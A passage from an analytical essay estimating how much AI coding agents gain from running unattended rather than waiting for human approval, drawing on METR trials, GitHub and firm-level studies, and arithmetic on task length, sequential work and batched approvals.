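If human time per task is fixed, a week-long task is best, even though it fails two times out of three. If human time grows in proportion to task length, the shortest tasks are best, and above 16 hours she would be better off doing the work herself. The table favours long tasks because it assumes that she recognises every failure within her 30 minutes.

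It also uses METR's self-contained tasks. For OpenAI's internal work, Faisal gives an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes. If briefing and review take 30 minutes, delegating a 16-minute task saves no time. At 80% success, delegation saves time only on tasks that would take a person more than 37.5 minutes. Until agents can handle longer tasks of this kind, more agents and longer running hours only increase the time lost. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

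### Work that can't be divided

Some jobs are a single chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose one needs 100 hours of agent work. If the programmer answers its requests at once, a gated agent works five sixths of the time, so it needs 120 office hours, or three weeks. An ungated agent needs two and a half weeks of office hours, or just over four days if it runs day and night. A hundred agents running day and night would also need just over four days.

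Longer running hours therefore make this job 4.2 times faster, removing the waits makes it 1.2 times faster, and adding agents doesn't speed it up. The job also needs an agent that can stay on course for 100 hours, or a person who checks it along the way.

Even a little sequential work can greatly reduce the gain from adding agents. In the earlier project, with 95 hours of divisible work and five hours that had to be done in order, five agents would finish in 24 hours and 100 agents in about six. Going from five agents to 100 would make the project about four times faster instead of 20, a slightly smaller gain than running agents day and night. The programmer would get the full factor of 20 only with many such projects to spread the agents over.

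### The case for many short tasks

Human time per task also falls if one briefing covers a long list of tasks. A hundred half-hour jobs that follow the same instructions give an agent 50 hours of work, and no single job needs a long time horizon.

In METR's analysis of its own staff's work with Claude Code, discussed below, one person asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a written standard. The request took the person two messages and about four minutes, and the work would have taken an engineer an estimated 785 minutes. The work was 23 tasks of about 34 minutes each, which 23 agents could have done at once, rather than a single 13-hour task.

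Half an hour may be a good size for such pieces. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length above that. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should therefore make each piece much easier, but cutting it into three-minute pieces would add little further benefit.

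When a computer checks the results, short tasks also make better use of the agents. On the curve above, three-hour tasks succeed 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 50%, so an agent produces 1.6 times as much accepted work per hour attempted on the three-hour tasks. Long tasks are better when a person must spend a fixed amount of attention on each task, because they yield more accepted work for that attention.

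The best evidence for this view is the mathematics that FunSearch and the Fermat agents built from many small pieces that a computer could check. Models also improve fastest on this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

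So most of the agent-hours in the first table require a long list of separate jobs and a check that people trust, not a model that can complete long tasks. Task length matters much more where either the list or the check is missing.

### METR's productivity trials

Evidence from people at work shows much smaller gains than a factor of 117. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

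METR considers the second trial's results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) compares an overall speed-up of about 6% with estimates of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers.

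Concurrent work also made it hard for some developers to report how long a task took, because they did something unrelated while the agent worked. Suppose a bug would take a programmer 45 minutes to fix by hand. She spends five minutes briefing an agent, and it finishes an hour after she started. The fix took a third longer with the agent but needed only a ninth as much of her attention. Neither figure measures her total output, which depends on what she did in the other 55 minutes and how long she spends on review.

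The trials also assigned developers one issue at a time, so they could hardly detect a gain from running several agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points this out and tries another method. It examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. The analysis divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed a message to any agent and leaving out periods when agents ran alone.

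Time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest figure, 11.6, averaged 2.32 main agents at once, and the person with the lowest, 2.1, averaged 1.05. The top user had 2.2 times as many agents but 5.5 times the time savings, so the number of agents can't explain the whole difference. That person also wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. This fits the idea that people can use more agents when each needs less attention. But the seven people did different work, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

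METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise skip. In a small sample, such jobs made up about 47% of the time one staff member's work was estimated to take without AI. Similarly, in a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work became were only 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-reported estimates, and developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

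METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids the problem with clock time. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares two models, so it doesn't measure the autonomy premium, but the same design could if all participants used one model and half had to approve its actions.

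### From code to finished products

In larger datasets, gains shrink between writing code and releasing a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Saved changes to code rose by a cumulative 140% with interactive coding agents and by 180% once developers also had autonomous ones, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

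The difference between the 140% and 180% increases is the closest thing in these data to a measure of what autonomy adds. Coding activity goes from 2.4 to 2.8 times its original level, a rise of about 17%. The tools also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, and most developers probably ran far fewer than 100 agents. Demirer and colleagues note that autonomous agents can produce whole pull requests but people still have to review them.

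Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern at 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions.

A simple model suggests how far extra code can raise output even without a shortage of reviewers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then

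increase in research output = (increase in code)^β

This β is unrelated to the one in METR's success curve. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because some of the extra code is wordier or less useful. By the same formula, a fleet that wrote 20 times as much code would produce about 4.5 times the output.

The effect on a whole company can be smaller still, since research also needs computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR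 found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Gated and unattended agents both contribute to the estimated speedup, so it doesn't show how much autonomy adds.

### Which work gains from what

The main source of the premium depends on whether the work can be divided and who checks it. Batched approval can replace only some of these gains.

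| Kind of work | Main source of the premium | What batched approval can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Many short jobs that a computer can check | Number of agents | A small part, unless one approval covers the whole list |
| One long chain of steps | Running hours, if the agent stays on course | Almost nothing, because each wait for a sitting delays the chain |
| Experiments on one shared instrument | Running hours | Some daytime work, but not nights or weekends |
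| Code changes that people read | Time the reviewer no longer spends answering requests | Most of it |
| Planning and other open-ended work | Usually little | Little is lost by keeping the gates |

At the ceilings calculated earlier for batching, answering six requests from the same agent together gives 686 agent-hours in a 40-hour week, and covering all six with one decision gives 1,200. The second figure is higher than the 840 agent-hours from five unattended agents working day and night for a week, but far below the 16,800 from a hundred.

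When a person reviews every change, batching closes most of the gap between working with gates and working without them. Answering six requests together cuts the human time per change from 32 minutes to 23.5. The programmer can then handle 102 changes a week and accept 51, compared with 60 if she removed the gates. Removing them would give her less than 1.2 times as many accepted changes, down from 1.6 times without batching. With the gates in place, she can still refuse a dangerous command before it runs.

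For a list of short jobs, she could go further and approve them all before the agents start. With no gates during the run, the agents would be unattended, and her approval would be part of the briefing.
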